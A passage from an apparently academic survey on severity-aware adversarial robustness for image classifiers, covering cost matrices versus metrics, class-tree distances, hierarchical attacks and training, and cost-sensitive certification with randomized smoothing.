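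The direction of a mistake can make a large practical difference. Barata and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on 10,015 images of seven skin conditions, and it recognised 61.4% of the melanomas in a test set. They then trained a second model on top of it, using a table of rewards and penalties that three dermatologists had agreed on. This model recognised 79.5% of the melanomas, and average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. Nobody attacked either model, so the result supports using asymmetric penalties in training but does not measure robustness.

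Their table also rewards correct diagnoses by amounts that depend on the disease, so the entries for correct diagnoses are not zero. Subtracting each entry from the reward for the correct diagnosis in its row turns the rewards into harms and gives every correct diagnosis a harm of zero, as the identity rule requires.

Asymmetry by itself does not prevent anyone from adding costs along a chain. Suppose reading a speed limit too high costs 1 per mph, and reading it too low costs 0.1 per mph. Reading 30 as 50 then costs 20, and the reverse costs 2. The triangle inequality still holds, because a detour must cover at least as much ground upwards and downwards as the direct route. If C(a, b) is the cost of reading a as b and y is the true label, the bound on the error under attack becomes

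C(y, f(x′)) ≤ C(y, f(x)) + C(f(x), f(x′))

with the labels in the order in which the confusions happen. Scheirer and colleagues call a function that lacks only symmetry a quasimetric, and one that lacks only the triangle inequality a semimetric, though other authors use these names differently.

### Checking a real severity table

The traffic-sign study grades confusions between the 43 classes of GTSRB, a benchmark of German road signs, after an analysis of how each could affect driving. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 a minor effect, and level 2 a possible serious accident. The study prints an excerpt that covers five of the signs. In the table, the true sign is on the left and the prediction along the top:

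| True sign | Stop | Danger | Go right | Limit 60 | Limit 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Danger | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Limit 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Limit 120 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

Symmetry fails only between "go right" and the two speed limits. The triangle inequality fails in 12 of the 60 ways to choose a start, a detour and an end from the five signs. In these 12, the direct confusion has a greater harm than the two steps of the detour combined. Setting γ = 2 would be enough for eight of them. The other four all pass through "go right", and no γ is enough for them. For example, the harm is 0 for stop → go right and 0 for go right → limit 60, but 2 for stop → limit 60.

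This can make a seemingly perfect guarantee fail. Suppose a model classifies an unaltered stop sign as "go right", an error the table rates as harmless. An attacker then changes the prediction to "limit 60", and the table rates the change from "go right" to "limit 60" as harmless too. If no other outcome is possible, the model is robust at this image with δ = 0. The clean error also has a harm of 0, so the sum is 0, yet the car now reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, which is a level 2 error.

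Taking the larger of the two directions makes the excerpt symmetric. Only the entries from "go right" to the two speed limits change, rising from 0 to 1. For each of the ten triples that the five signs form, the table below lists the three distances and the γ the triple needs, first on the severity levels and then on the scores of 0, 1 and 10 that the study assigns to those levels. A γ of 1 means the ordinary triangle inequality holds.

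| Signs in the triple | Number of triples | Levels | γ on levels | γ on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits and stop | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both limits and either danger or go right | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| One limit, stop, and either danger or go right | 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| One limit, danger and go right | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop, danger and go right | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

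The excerpt therefore needs γ = 2 on levels and γ = 10 on scores. If we added the two directions instead of taking the larger, levels would need γ = 4. In the stop-sign example, the attacker's change from "go right" to "limit 60" now counts as 1, so the bound on the total is 2 × (0 + 1) = 2 on levels and 10 × (0 + 1) = 10 on scores. Both equal the true values, but 10 is the worst score in the table, so the bound on scores excludes no score in the table. Adding classes can raise γ but not lower it, because the full table contains every triple in the excerpt.

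Whether a table of harms forms a metric depends on the numbers assigned to the levels of severity as well as their order. The study's excerpt for a second set of signs, ArTS, is symmetric and contains only 1s and 2s between different signs. It is a metric because the distances along any route through a third sign add up to at least 2. With scores of 1 and 10 instead, the same excerpt needs γ = 5.

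### Forcing harms into a metric

The symmetric version of the GTSRB excerpt still breaks the ordinary triangle inequality, because stop and danger are at distance 0 but are at different distances from the speed limits. Changing two of its ten distances is enough to fix this, and there are two natural ways to do it:

- Lower the distance from stop to each speed limit from 2 to 1. Reading a stop sign as a 120 limit then counts as a minor error.
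- Raise the distances from stop to danger and from stop to go right from 0 to 1. Two confusions that the study considers harmless then count as minor errors.

Either change produces a pseudometric, but raising is safer because every distance is then at least as large as the harm it represents. A certificate that keeps the distance within δ therefore also keeps the harm within δ. After lowering, a certificate for δ = 1 could allow a level 2 accident.

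*Structural Tractability Frontiers for Metric Repair* (Etgar, Gilbert and Tucker-Foltz, 2026) studies the general problem of changing as few distances as possible so that the triangle inequality holds. An efficient algorithm exists if distances may only go down, but lowering the distances in a table of harms understates harm. If distances may only go up, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. This need not prevent the repair of a table of 43 classes, especially if a few more changes than necessary are acceptable.

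A cruder repair, which Scheirer and colleagues recall, always works: adding a large enough constant to the distances between different points makes the triangle inequality hold. For the levels in the symmetric excerpt, adding 1 is enough and gives 1, 2 and 3. For the scores, the constant must be at least 9, which turns 0, 1 and 10 into 9, 10 and 19. A serious confusion then counts less than twice as much as a minor one, instead of ten times as much. As the constant grows, all confusions become nearly equal, and the measure approaches exact agreement, which the graded distance was meant to replace.

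A metric supports arguments and tools that a raw table does not. Kumar and Goldstein's certificate relies on symmetry and the triangle inequality, and gets weaker as γ grows. Etgar and colleagues warn that search programs which use the triangle inequality to skip candidates can silently return the wrong nearest neighbour when the inequality fails. Checking the axioms is also a good way to find mistakes in the table. In this table, reading "go right" as a speed limit is harmless but the reverse is not, which is odd, and whoever maintains the table should be able to say whether that was deliberate.

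### Keeping a cost matrix

The argument for leaving the table unchanged is that harm need not behave like distance. Reading a stop sign as "danger" may be acceptable because both make the car slow down, and confusing "danger" with a speed limit may be a minor error, but reading a stop sign as a speed limit is still unsafe. These three judgements are compatible because the harm of one confusion need not be limited by the sum of the other two.

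Human judgements of similarity also violate the axioms. Scheirer and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people judged whether two block letters were the same, and the order of the letters affected their answers. In later experiments by Tversky and Gati, judgements violated the triangle inequality, under the assumption that distances along a line add up exactly.

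Scheirer and colleagues also compared 20 published results on a face-matching benchmark. The best method that used a true metric reached 85.65% accuracy, and the best that did not reached 93.30%. This is weak evidence against metrics, because the non-metric methods were mostly newer and several used additional information. The comparison also concerns distances between faces, which a program can learn from data, whereas harms come from people's judgements about consequences.

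Many robustness claims never add the cost of mistaking class A for B to the cost of mistaking B for C. If an attacker wants to turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign, only one entry of the table matters. Xin and colleagues can certify a model for any cost matrix, even one that is asymmetric or violates the triangle inequality, because they take one seed class at a time and check which costly target classes an attacker could reach.

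A cost matrix is therefore the better choice for local claims that start from a known true label. A metric is worth using despite its distortions when an argument has to go through an intermediate label, as it does when a deployed model's clean prediction may be wrong. If the metric is never smaller than the costs, engineers can use the metric to prove a bound and the original costs to report how much harm an attack caused.

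### Distances from an order, a tree or a table

Designers can avoid repairs by choosing a structure that guarantees the triangle inequality. If the labels have a natural order, as speed limits do, designers can place them on a line and use the gap between two positions as the distance. If the labels fall into groups within groups, designers can arrange them in a tree and use the height of the smallest group that contains both labels. A free table lets designers set the harm of each confusion separately.

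| | Order | Tree | Free table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to choose for 43 classes | 43 positions | At most 42 group heights, plus the tree itself | 1,806 costs |
| Triangle inequality | Holds | Holds in a stronger form | Needs checking |
| Harm that depends on direction | Possible with different rates up and down | Not possible | Possible |
| Typical weakness | Some labels, such as stop, have no natural position | Close labels can land in different groups | Entries can contradict each other |

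Trees suit kinds of signs better than they suit numbers, such as speed limits. Suppose a tree has a slow group of 20, 30 and 40 and a fast group of 50, 60 and 70, each of height 1, joined in a group of height 2. Reading 40 as 50 then has a harm of 2, the same as reading 20 as 70. Reading 20 as 40 has a harm of only 1, even though those speeds are further apart than 40 and 50.

Distances from group heights in a tree satisfy d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)), so a chain of steps of at most δ never gets further than δ from where it started. This makes global robustness nearly as restrictive as exact agreement. On a line, steps of 10 mph can lead from 20 to 70, but with the tree above and δ = 1, no chain of permitted steps can cross from the slow group to the fast one. If the input region is connected, a globally robust classifier must therefore give either every image a slow limit or every image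 a fast one.

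## Distance measured on a tree of classes

On a tree of classes, the distance between two labels is the height of the smallest group that contains both, which is called their lowest common ancestor. The biological classification of species is one such tree. Another is WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific and supplies the classes of ImageNet. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, define a group's height as the number of steps from it down to its furthest label. In this small example, the heights are in brackets:

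- Everything (3)
  - Mammals (2)
    - Canines (1): wolf, fox
    - Equines (1): horse, zebra
  - Vehicles (2)
    - Cars (1): taxi, jeep
    - Boats (1): ferry, canoe

Mistaking a wolf for a fox has a distance of 1, for a horse 2, and for a taxi 3. The number of labels within a given distance of wolf, counting wolf itself, doubles with each level, from two at distance 1 to four at distance 2 and eight at distance 3. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, therefore recommend thinking of the height as a logarithm.

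The stronger form of the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)), holds because two groups in a tree that share a label are always nested. The smallest group containing a and b shares the label b with the smallest group containing b and c, so the larger of the two contains all three labels. The smallest group containing a and c therefore cannot be higher than that larger group.

A tolerance on a tree is therefore equivalent to exact agreement about groups. With δ = 1 and a clean prediction of wolf, the classifier may output wolf or fox, so it is robust exactly when its prediction stays canine. Any method for exact agreement then works on a tree after relabelling classes by group. Suppose that, under noise with σ = 0.5, a network predicts wolf 50% of the time, fox 40% and taxi 10%. Randomized smoothing certifies "wolf" only to a radius of 0.06, because fox is a close second, but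 it certifies "canine" to 0.64, because wolf and fox count together.

Real trees are often lopsided, which makes the exact definition of distance important. *Hier-COS* (2025) points out that the lowest possible score for a mistake on a class depends on the distance to its nearest relative. If that distance is 5, every mistake on the class scores at least 5. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) uses a different formula, f(y) − f(ancestor), where y is the true class and f is a number attached to each node of the tree. If f is the depth below the root, this distance is symmetric only when all labels are equally deep.

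### Errors that leave the group

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use a tree with a single layer of groups between the labels and the root. They call the labels fine classes and the groups coarse classes. An altered image x′ is a hierarchical adversarial example if it meets four conditions:

1. The network classifies the original image x correctly.
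2. The change from x to x′ stays within the perturbation budget.
3. The network gives x′ a wrong fine class.
4. That fine class belongs to a different coarse class.

The first three conditions describe an ordinary adversarial example. The fourth sets a tolerance of δ = 1 on a tree of height 2.

Ordinary attacks are bad at finding examples that change the coarse class. CIFAR-10 has two coarse classes, animals and vehicles, which contain six and four fine classes. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on an undefended network for 20 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack changed the fine class of every image that the network had classified correctly, but about 80% of the wrong labels were still in the right coarse class, so the network appeared to have a coarse accuracy of about 80%. A wrong label picked at random would be in the right coarse class roughly half the time.

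Their own attack targets each fine class outside the true coarse class in turn and stops at the first success. It reduced the figure for the undefended network from 80% to 0%, and for an adversarially trained network from 87% to 72%.

As a defence, they split the classifier into parts. A coarse network estimates the probability of each coarse class z, and a separate fine network for each z estimates the probabilities of the fine classes within it. Multiplying the two gives the final probability:

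P(y | x) = P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

If the coarse network gives "vehicle" 0.9 and the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.8, the probability of "truck" is 0.72. Each network is adversarially trained separately. The table shows the share of images on which the attack failed for every target.

| Dataset | Coarse classes | Fine classes | Single network | Coarse-then-fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 72.0% | 79.5% |
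| Subset of CIFAR-100 | 5 | 25 | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 24.0% | 24.4% |

The last row is weak evidence. Ma and colleagues attacked only 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, so the gain is four images, and the 21 small networks together have about four times as many parameters as the single large one. Accuracy on clean images also fell from 58.6% to 48.5%. The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because the three small networks have fewer parameters than the single one, although clean accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 79.8%. With TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, the gains in the three rows were 1.5, 10.9 and 0.1 points.

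They also tried a defence that needs less computation, in which a single network trains on a loss with an added term for the coarse class. On CIFAR-10, its coarse accuracy under ordinary untargeted PGD was 87.4%, compared with 84.1% for a network trained on the usual loss. When the attacker used the new loss, the figures were 81.1% and 78.0%. These untargeted attacks made the network trained on the new loss look more robust, but when the attacker tried every distant target, its coarse accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 77.4% for the other network.

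### Attacks that aim for distance

A taller tree allows finer grades of severity. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used iNaturalist-H, a set of photographs of 1,010 species that Bertinetto and colleagues prepared. Its tree groups the species into 72 genera, 57 families, 34 orders, 9 classes, 4 phyla and 3 kingdoms, with a root above them. Two species of the same genus are at distance 1, and an animal and a plant are at distance 7. The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

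Jeanneret and colleagues built three attacks by changing the loss that PGD maximises. Let s_j be the network's score for species j, and y the true species. The usual loss is

−log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_j) )

where the sum runs over all species.

- **Near classes only.** The sum covers only species within distance h of y, so the attack pushes the prediction towards close relatives.
- **Far classes only.** The sum covers y and the species at distance h or more. With h = 1 this is ordinary PGD.
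- **Parent node.** The attack merges the species into their groups at height h, gives each group the highest score among its members, and computes the loss over groups.

Ordinary PGD tends to produce mild errors because the gradient of the usual loss pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a network gives an image of a wolf the probabilities wolf 0.70, fox 0.25 and taxi 0.01. PGD then pushes "fox" 25 times as hard as "taxi". Fox is in the same group as wolf, so the parent-node attack at height 1 gains nothing from "fox" and pushes towards other groups instead.

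The table gives results on validation images for a network trained and attacked with a budget of 4/255, using 50 steps. The average mistake is the mean tree distance over misclassified images only. The last column is the average mistake multiplied by the share of misclassified images, so a correct answer counts as 0.

| Attack | Still correct | Average mistake | Mean distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
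| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | 2.20 |
| Near classes, h = 1 | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.54 |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| Far classes, h = 4 | 15.56% | 3.34 | 2.82 |
| Parent node, h = 1 | 15.12% | 3.38 | 2.87 |
| Parent node, h = 3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 2.85 |
| Parent node, h = 6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 2.58 |

The average mistakes look similar because they include errors on the 69% of images that the network got wrong before any attack. Among the images that an attack flipped, the parent-node attack raised the average mistake by 0.86 to 1.67 compared with ordinary PGD.

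The attack also flipped fewer images than ordinary PGD. At height 6, where it has to move the prediction into another kingdom, it flipped about 8% of all images, compared with 19% for ordinary PGD. At that height, its mean distance over all images was also lower. The best attack therefore depends on what the evaluation measures. Ordinary PGD maximises classification loss, so it is the natural choice only when every error counts the same.

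The parent-node attack at height δ is the natural attack for testing an (ε, δ) claim on a tree, because it searches for exactly the outputs that would disprove the claim. The result to report is the share of images that the attack moves out of their group, which accuracy and average distance don't measure.

Evaluators should also attack images that the network already gets wrong, because an attack can turn a mild error into a severe one. The runs in the table attacked only correctly classified images. Jeanneret and colleagues also combined the parent-node attack at height 3 with AutoAttack and applied the combination to every image whose order the network had right, even if the species was wrong. The average mistake rose to 4.32, but the share of correct answers, 16.65%, was almost the same as for the parent-node attack alone, so much of the extra severity must come from images that were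 already misclassified.

An attacker who wants to maximise average distance can add up the losses at every level. In an even tree, the distance between two labels equals the number of levels at which they differ, counting the labels as the first level. Wolf and horse differ as labels and as small groups but are both mammals, so their distance is 2. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, train against an attack of this kind. The attack's loss covers the labels and five levels of parent classes, with weights that fall from 1 to 1/6.

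They started with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. They found that three robust versions of CLIP, all trained with attacks on individual classes, did poorly when an attack aimed at parent classes, such as "equine" for a horse. Their own version averaged 44.34% robust accuracy over 15 datasets at a budget of 1/255, and 45.39% when they used five different trees, compared with 43.88% for the best earlier method. These accuracies are for individual classes, so they don't measure how much severity fell, but they suggest that training on a tree doesn't have to make a model less robust in the usual sense.

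Adding losses together does not guarantee a strong attack, as Ma and colleagues' network with the coarse-class term showed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports a related result for models that map land-cover change from aerial or satellite images taken on two dates. Attacks that directly optimised the final map were the most consistent overall, while combining the losses of two intermediate outputs did not reliably strengthen an attack.

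Trying each distant target is slow when there are many classes, so it helps to know which to try first. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compared ways of choosing targets using the class names. CLIP was better than WordNet at identifying distant labels that are hard to reach, and about as good at identifying close ones.

Class distances can also affect which perturbations the attacker's budget allows. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) measure a perturbation by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes. They can weight this measure by WordNet distance, so that a move towards a more distant class counts as a larger change. The prediction must still stay exactly the same.

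### Training from coarse classes to fine ones

Jeanneret and colleagues also used the tree to train a more robust network. They first trained a classifier for the three kingdoms on attacked images. Then they replaced its output layer with one for the phyla, copied each kingdom's weights to all its phyla, and continued training. They repeated this down to the species, which they reached after 35% of the training steps. The table compares the result with ordinary adversarial training on validation images, using 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

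| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean average mistake | Accuracy under PGD | Average mistake under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 29.64% | 3.25 | 11.07% | 3.25 |
| Coarse to fine, new output weights | 34.02% | 3.04 | 11.90% | 3.05 |
| Coarse to fine, copied weights | 34.11% | 2.98 | 12.15% | 3.01 |

Most of the gain comes from learning coarse classes first. Copying the weights adds a little, but the schedule matters more. With evenly spaced switches between levels, accuracy under PGD was 10.52%, worse than training on species alone. Even the best version misclassified almost 88% of images under attack. On the test set, the method raised accuracy under the three tree attacks by 1.45 to 1.91 points and reduced the average mistake by 0.16 to 0.18, averaged over budgets from 4/255 to 8/255.

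Karthik and colleagues change how the classifier picks its answer without changing its training. It picks the label with the lowest expected distance from the truth instead of the most probable label. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.40 to wolf, 0.35 to taxi and 0.25 to jeep. The expected distance is 1.8 for "wolf" and 1.45 for "taxi", so the classifier answers "taxi". This method reduces accuracy very little. However, the triangle inequality implies that, for any metric, it never changes an answer whose probability is above one half, so it is of little use against attacks that produce confident errors.

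Adversarial training that doesn't use the tree may make the remaining errors worse. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50's mistakes on CIFAR-100 were considerably further from the true class than an ordinary ResNet-50's, even on heavily perturbed images. Ma and colleagues found a smaller effect on CIFAR-10. On clean images, 84% of mistakes stayed in the right coarse class for both the ordinary network and the one given standard adversarial training, compared with 77% for the one trained with TRADES.

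Abreu and colleagues got better results by training a network in two stages. They first trained it on images attacked towards one of the five classes most similar to the true class, with the label split equally between the true class and the target, and then trained it normally. Of all the networks they compared, this one made the mildest mistakes on heavily perturbed images. Under the most severe natural corruptions, such as blurring and noise, its mistakes were milder than the ordinary network's for 15 of the 19 types.

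### What an average mistake leaves out

All these comparisons of severity average over mistakes only, so the average can improve when a model gets worse. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images, each at distance 4. If it misclassifies 10 more, each at distance 1, the average distance of its mistakes falls from 4 to 2.5.

Karthik and colleagues found this in practice. Several methods presented as making better mistakes had made about as many severe mistakes as before and added a large number of mild ones. Bertinetto and colleagues' results on iNaturalist are a clear example. An ordinary network misclassified 44.0% of the images, and its mistakes had an average distance of 2.43. A network trained to place related classes close together had a lower average distance for its mistakes, 2.11, but misclassified 60.1% of the images. Over all images, the mean distance rose from 1.07 to 1.27.

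Karthik and colleagues therefore average the distance over all images. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) objects that this average mostly follows accuracy, because every correct answer contributes a distance of zero. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had dropped a hierarchical score years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary accuracy. The 2022 paper proposes a stricter test, in which the total distance of the mistakes must fall without their number rising.

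Jeanneret and colleagues' training passes this test. Accuracy under PGD rose while the average distance of a mistake fell, and the mean distance over all images fell from 2.89 to 2.64. A table of how many images are at each distance would be more informative than any of these averages, because readers could pick their own δ.

### Kinship and danger

The death cap, a deadly mushroom, belongs to the same genus as the edible Caesar's mushroom, so their distance in a biological tree is 1. Caesar's mushroom and the chanterelle are both edible, but the smallest group that contains them is a class, at height 4. A guarantee with δ = 1 would therefore permit confusing the death cap with Caesar's mushroom, which can be fatal, but rule out the harmless confusion of Caesar's mushroom with the chanterelle. The distance is also the same in both directions, although labeling a death cap edible can kill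 someone, while labeling an edible mushroom a death cap only wastes food.

The coarse classes of CIFAR-100 have similar problems. A crocodile and a turtle are both reptiles, so mistaking one for the other does not count as a hierarchical error. A bus is in one vehicle group, with bicycles and trains, while a streetcar is in another, with rockets and lawnmowers. Mistaking a bus for a streetcar is therefore a hierarchical error, but mistaking it for a bicycle is not.

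Ma and colleagues suggest that users can build their own tree around the confusions they care about. Evaluating a classifier with such a tree is easy, but training one with it may be harder. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled the iNaturalist tree and trained networks on it, the networks did far worse on the shuffled distances than they had on the real ones. They concluded that the data may limit how well a network can learn relationships chosen for a particular application.

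A tree based on danger would also make it easier for an attacker to cause high-distance errors. In a biological tree, close relatives often look alike, so the easiest errors to cause tend to be mild. This is one reason ordinary PGD looks fairly harmless on iNaturalist. If the tree puts a poisonous mushroom far from its edible lookalike, a tiny change to the image may cause an error of the greatest possible distance.

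## Guarantees against chosen confusions only

A tree assigns a distance to every pair of classes, but people who deploy a classifier often worry about only a few confusions, such as mistaking a malignant growth for a benign one. They can specify each of these confusions in a cost matrix. For each seed class y, the harmful set H(y) contains every target class k whose cost C(y, k) is above zero.

An image of class y is robust in this cost-sensitive sense if no permitted change makes the classifier output a class in H(y). The output may still change to any class outside H(y).

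Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed two measures based on this idea. Both use only images from seed classes with at least one harmful target. Cost-sensitive robust error is the share of those images that a certifier cannot prove robust. Robust cost also accounts for the size of the harm. It is the average, over the same images, of the total cost of the harmful targets that the certifier cannot rule out for each image.

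Suppose the cost is 10 for classifying a cat as a dog, 1 for classifying it as a truck, and 0 for any other mistake. If a certifier rules out both dog and truck for one cat image and neither for another, the robust error is 50% and the robust cost is (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5.

### Bounding the gap to each target

Zhang and Evans also published the first method for certifying a neural network's robustness under a cost matrix and training the network to improve it. Earlier work on attackers with unequal costs covered only simple models, such as naive Bayes spam filters, and tested them only against particular attacks.

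To change the label from y to k, an attacker has to raise the score of k above the score of y. For each k in the set of harmful targets H(y), the certifier computes a lower bound J(y, k) on the score of y minus the score of k under any attack within the budget. If J(y, k) is positive for every k in H(y), the certifier certifies the image. It can skip harmless targets because, like Tobler and colleagues' certifier, it treats each pair of classes separately.

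The smallest gap is hard to compute exactly because most units in these networks output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, and this function has a bend at zero. Zhang and Evans use a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018:

1. Work out the lowest and highest values, l and u, that each unit's weighted sum can take within the budget.
2. If l is negative and u is positive, let the unit's output lie anywhere between the bent function and the straight line that joins its two ends.
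3. Find a lower bound on the gap over this enlarged set of outputs. This is a linear problem, and one pass through a second network built from the first is enough to bound it.

If l is −1 and u is 3, for example, a weighted sum of 0 should give an output of 0, but the relaxed version allows anything up to 0.75. The enlarged set includes everything the real network can do, so J may be too low but never too high.

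The training loss uses the same bounds. For an image of a sensitive class it is

ordinary loss + λ · log(1 + Σ C(y, k) · exp(−J(y, k)))

where the sum runs over H(y) and λ sets the weight of robustness. With a single harmful target of cost 1, the logarithm is 0.13 when J is 2 and 2.13 when J is −2. Targets outside H(y) add nothing, so training makes no effort to protect against them.

The table compares this method with Wong and Kolter's, which trains a network to resist all confusions. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.2 for MNIST digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

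| Harmful confusions | Share of the 90 possible | Robust error, all-confusions training | Robust error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit → 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| 8 → any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any odd digit → any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Cat → plane | 1 | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Frog → bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog → any other class | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |

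Protecting against fewer confusions generally brings larger gains. The error for 4 → 9 fell by 90%, but the error for all odd digits fell by less than a third. According to Zhang and Evans, this is because ordinary robust training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent confusions that nobody cares about.

Accuracy on clean images did not drop. On CIFAR-10, the share of clean images misclassified fell from 31.80% to between 24.80% and 31.55%, depending on the task. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to the cost matrix, because the new loss has a separate term for clean accuracy and the baseline's loss does not.

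Another experiment used graded costs, loosely based on cheque forgery. Changing a digit to a larger one had a cost equal to the square of the difference, so 1 → 9 had a cost of 64 and 1 → 2 a cost of 1, while changing a digit to a smaller one had no cost. Robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. With the directions reversed, it fell from 3.344 to 1.549.

Taking costs into account without also training for robustness did not lower the robust cost. In a similar task, training a network only to avoid costly mistakes on clean images reduced the average cost of those mistakes from 0.054 to 0.016. The network's robust cost was still 85.197, the same as an ordinary network's, because the certifier could not rule out any costly target for either.

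The networks were small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was a quarter of the usual 8/255. Zhang and Evans call both datasets toys and say the method needs considerable progress before anyone can apply it to realistic problems. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, object that the method's performance depends heavily on Wong and Kolter's underlying method. Their approach protects chosen classes through adversarial training, which scales better but provides no certificate.

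### Adding up costs or taking the worst one

The ordinary network's robust cost of 85.197 can exceed 81, the largest cost in the matrix, because robust cost adds up outcomes that cannot all happen at once. If an attacker can turn a 0 into any other digit, the nine costs add up to 285, but one attack produces only one label, with a cost of at most 81. If each image counted only its highest-cost reachable target, the average for this network would be about 29.

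Risk under attack is usually measured as the highest loss within the attacker's budget around each input, averaged over all inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses this measure with a wide range of loss functions, but the attacker still gets only one outcome per input.

Robust cost and the worst single outcome can rank models differently. Suppose an attacker can turn an image into any of three classes under model A, each with a cost of 2, but into only one class under model B, with a cost of 5. Robust cost adds these up to 6 for A and 5 for B, so B looks safer. The worst single outcome has a cost of 2 under A and 5 under B, so by that measure A looks safer.

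Zhang and Evans chose the sum because they consider an image more vulnerable if an attacker can get it misclassified as more of the costly classes. That makes sense when the attacker's target is unknown, and training can reduce every term in the sum. But the sum does not estimate the harm from an attack.

The (ε, δ) definition concerns the worst outcome, so to certify that the harm of an attack stays within a tolerance δ, the harmful set need only contain the targets whose harm exceeds δ. Repeating this for several values of δ gives the smallest upper bound on harm that the certifier can prove for each image.

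### A certified radius for harmful targets

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks. Its standard radius depends on p_A, the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up. Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the likeliest harmful class. If p_H is the highest probability of any class in H(y), the groupwise radius is

R_group = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_H))

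No change smaller than R_group can turn the label into a harmful class. The pairwise radius R_pair(k) uses the probability of a single harmful class k instead of p_H and guarantees only that the label will not become k. The groupwise radius is therefore the smallest pairwise radius. All radii count as 0 if the smoothed classifier misclassifies the clean image.

The groupwise radius is never smaller than the standard one. The runner-up's probability, p_B, is the highest among all the wrong classes, while p_H is the highest among only the harmful ones, so p_H cannot exceed p_B. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, replacing p_B with p_H cannot reduce the radius. The two radii are equal when the runner-up is harmful.

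Suppose a network looks at noisy copies of a school crossing sign, with σ = 0.5. It answers "school crossing" 60% of the time, "cycles crossing" 30% and "70 limit" 5%, and spreads the rest over other harmless classes. Only "70 limit" is in the harmful set. The standard radius is

0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19

because "cycles crossing" is the runner-up. The groupwise radius is

0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645) = 0.47

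Between these two distances, the label may change to "cycles crossing" or any other harmless class, but not to "70 limit". If someone wrongly leaves a dangerous class out of the harmful set, the certificate does not rule out a change to that class.

A short proof uses a result that Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote. Moving the image a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability by at most r/σ. At a distance of 0.4, "school crossing" therefore stays at or above 29% and "70 limit" at or below 20%, so "70 limit" cannot become the label. But "cycles crossing" could rise to 61% and become the label.

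Merging the two crossing signs into one class, as on a tree, would raise the radius to 0.73, but the classifier would then label both only as "crossing". The cost-sensitive radius keeps the individual labels and works for tables that do not sort the classes into groups.

Using either radius requires choosing a row of the cost matrix. On a test set, the true label determines the row. A deployed system has only its own prediction, so if it has mistaken a malignant growth for a benign one, it uses the row for the harms of misclassifying a benign growth.

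### Estimating the radius from noisy copies

The probabilities p_A and p_H have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues compute a lower limit on p_A and assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so that p_B is at most 1 − p_A. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes this as the standard simplification. It works well when only two classes are in contention, but it would waste the advantage of the new radius, because it ignores how rare the harmful classes are. Xin and colleagues therefore estimate both probabilities. If m is the number of harmful classes and α is the accepted chance of error, their algorithm works as follows:

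1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and call the most frequent label A.
2. Classify a large batch and count how often each label occurs.
3. Compute the standard radius from a lower limit on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most α.
4. Compute a second lower limit on p_A, this time with an error probability of α/2. For each harmful class, compute an upper limit on its probability with an error probability of α/(2m). Use the highest of these upper limits as p_H.
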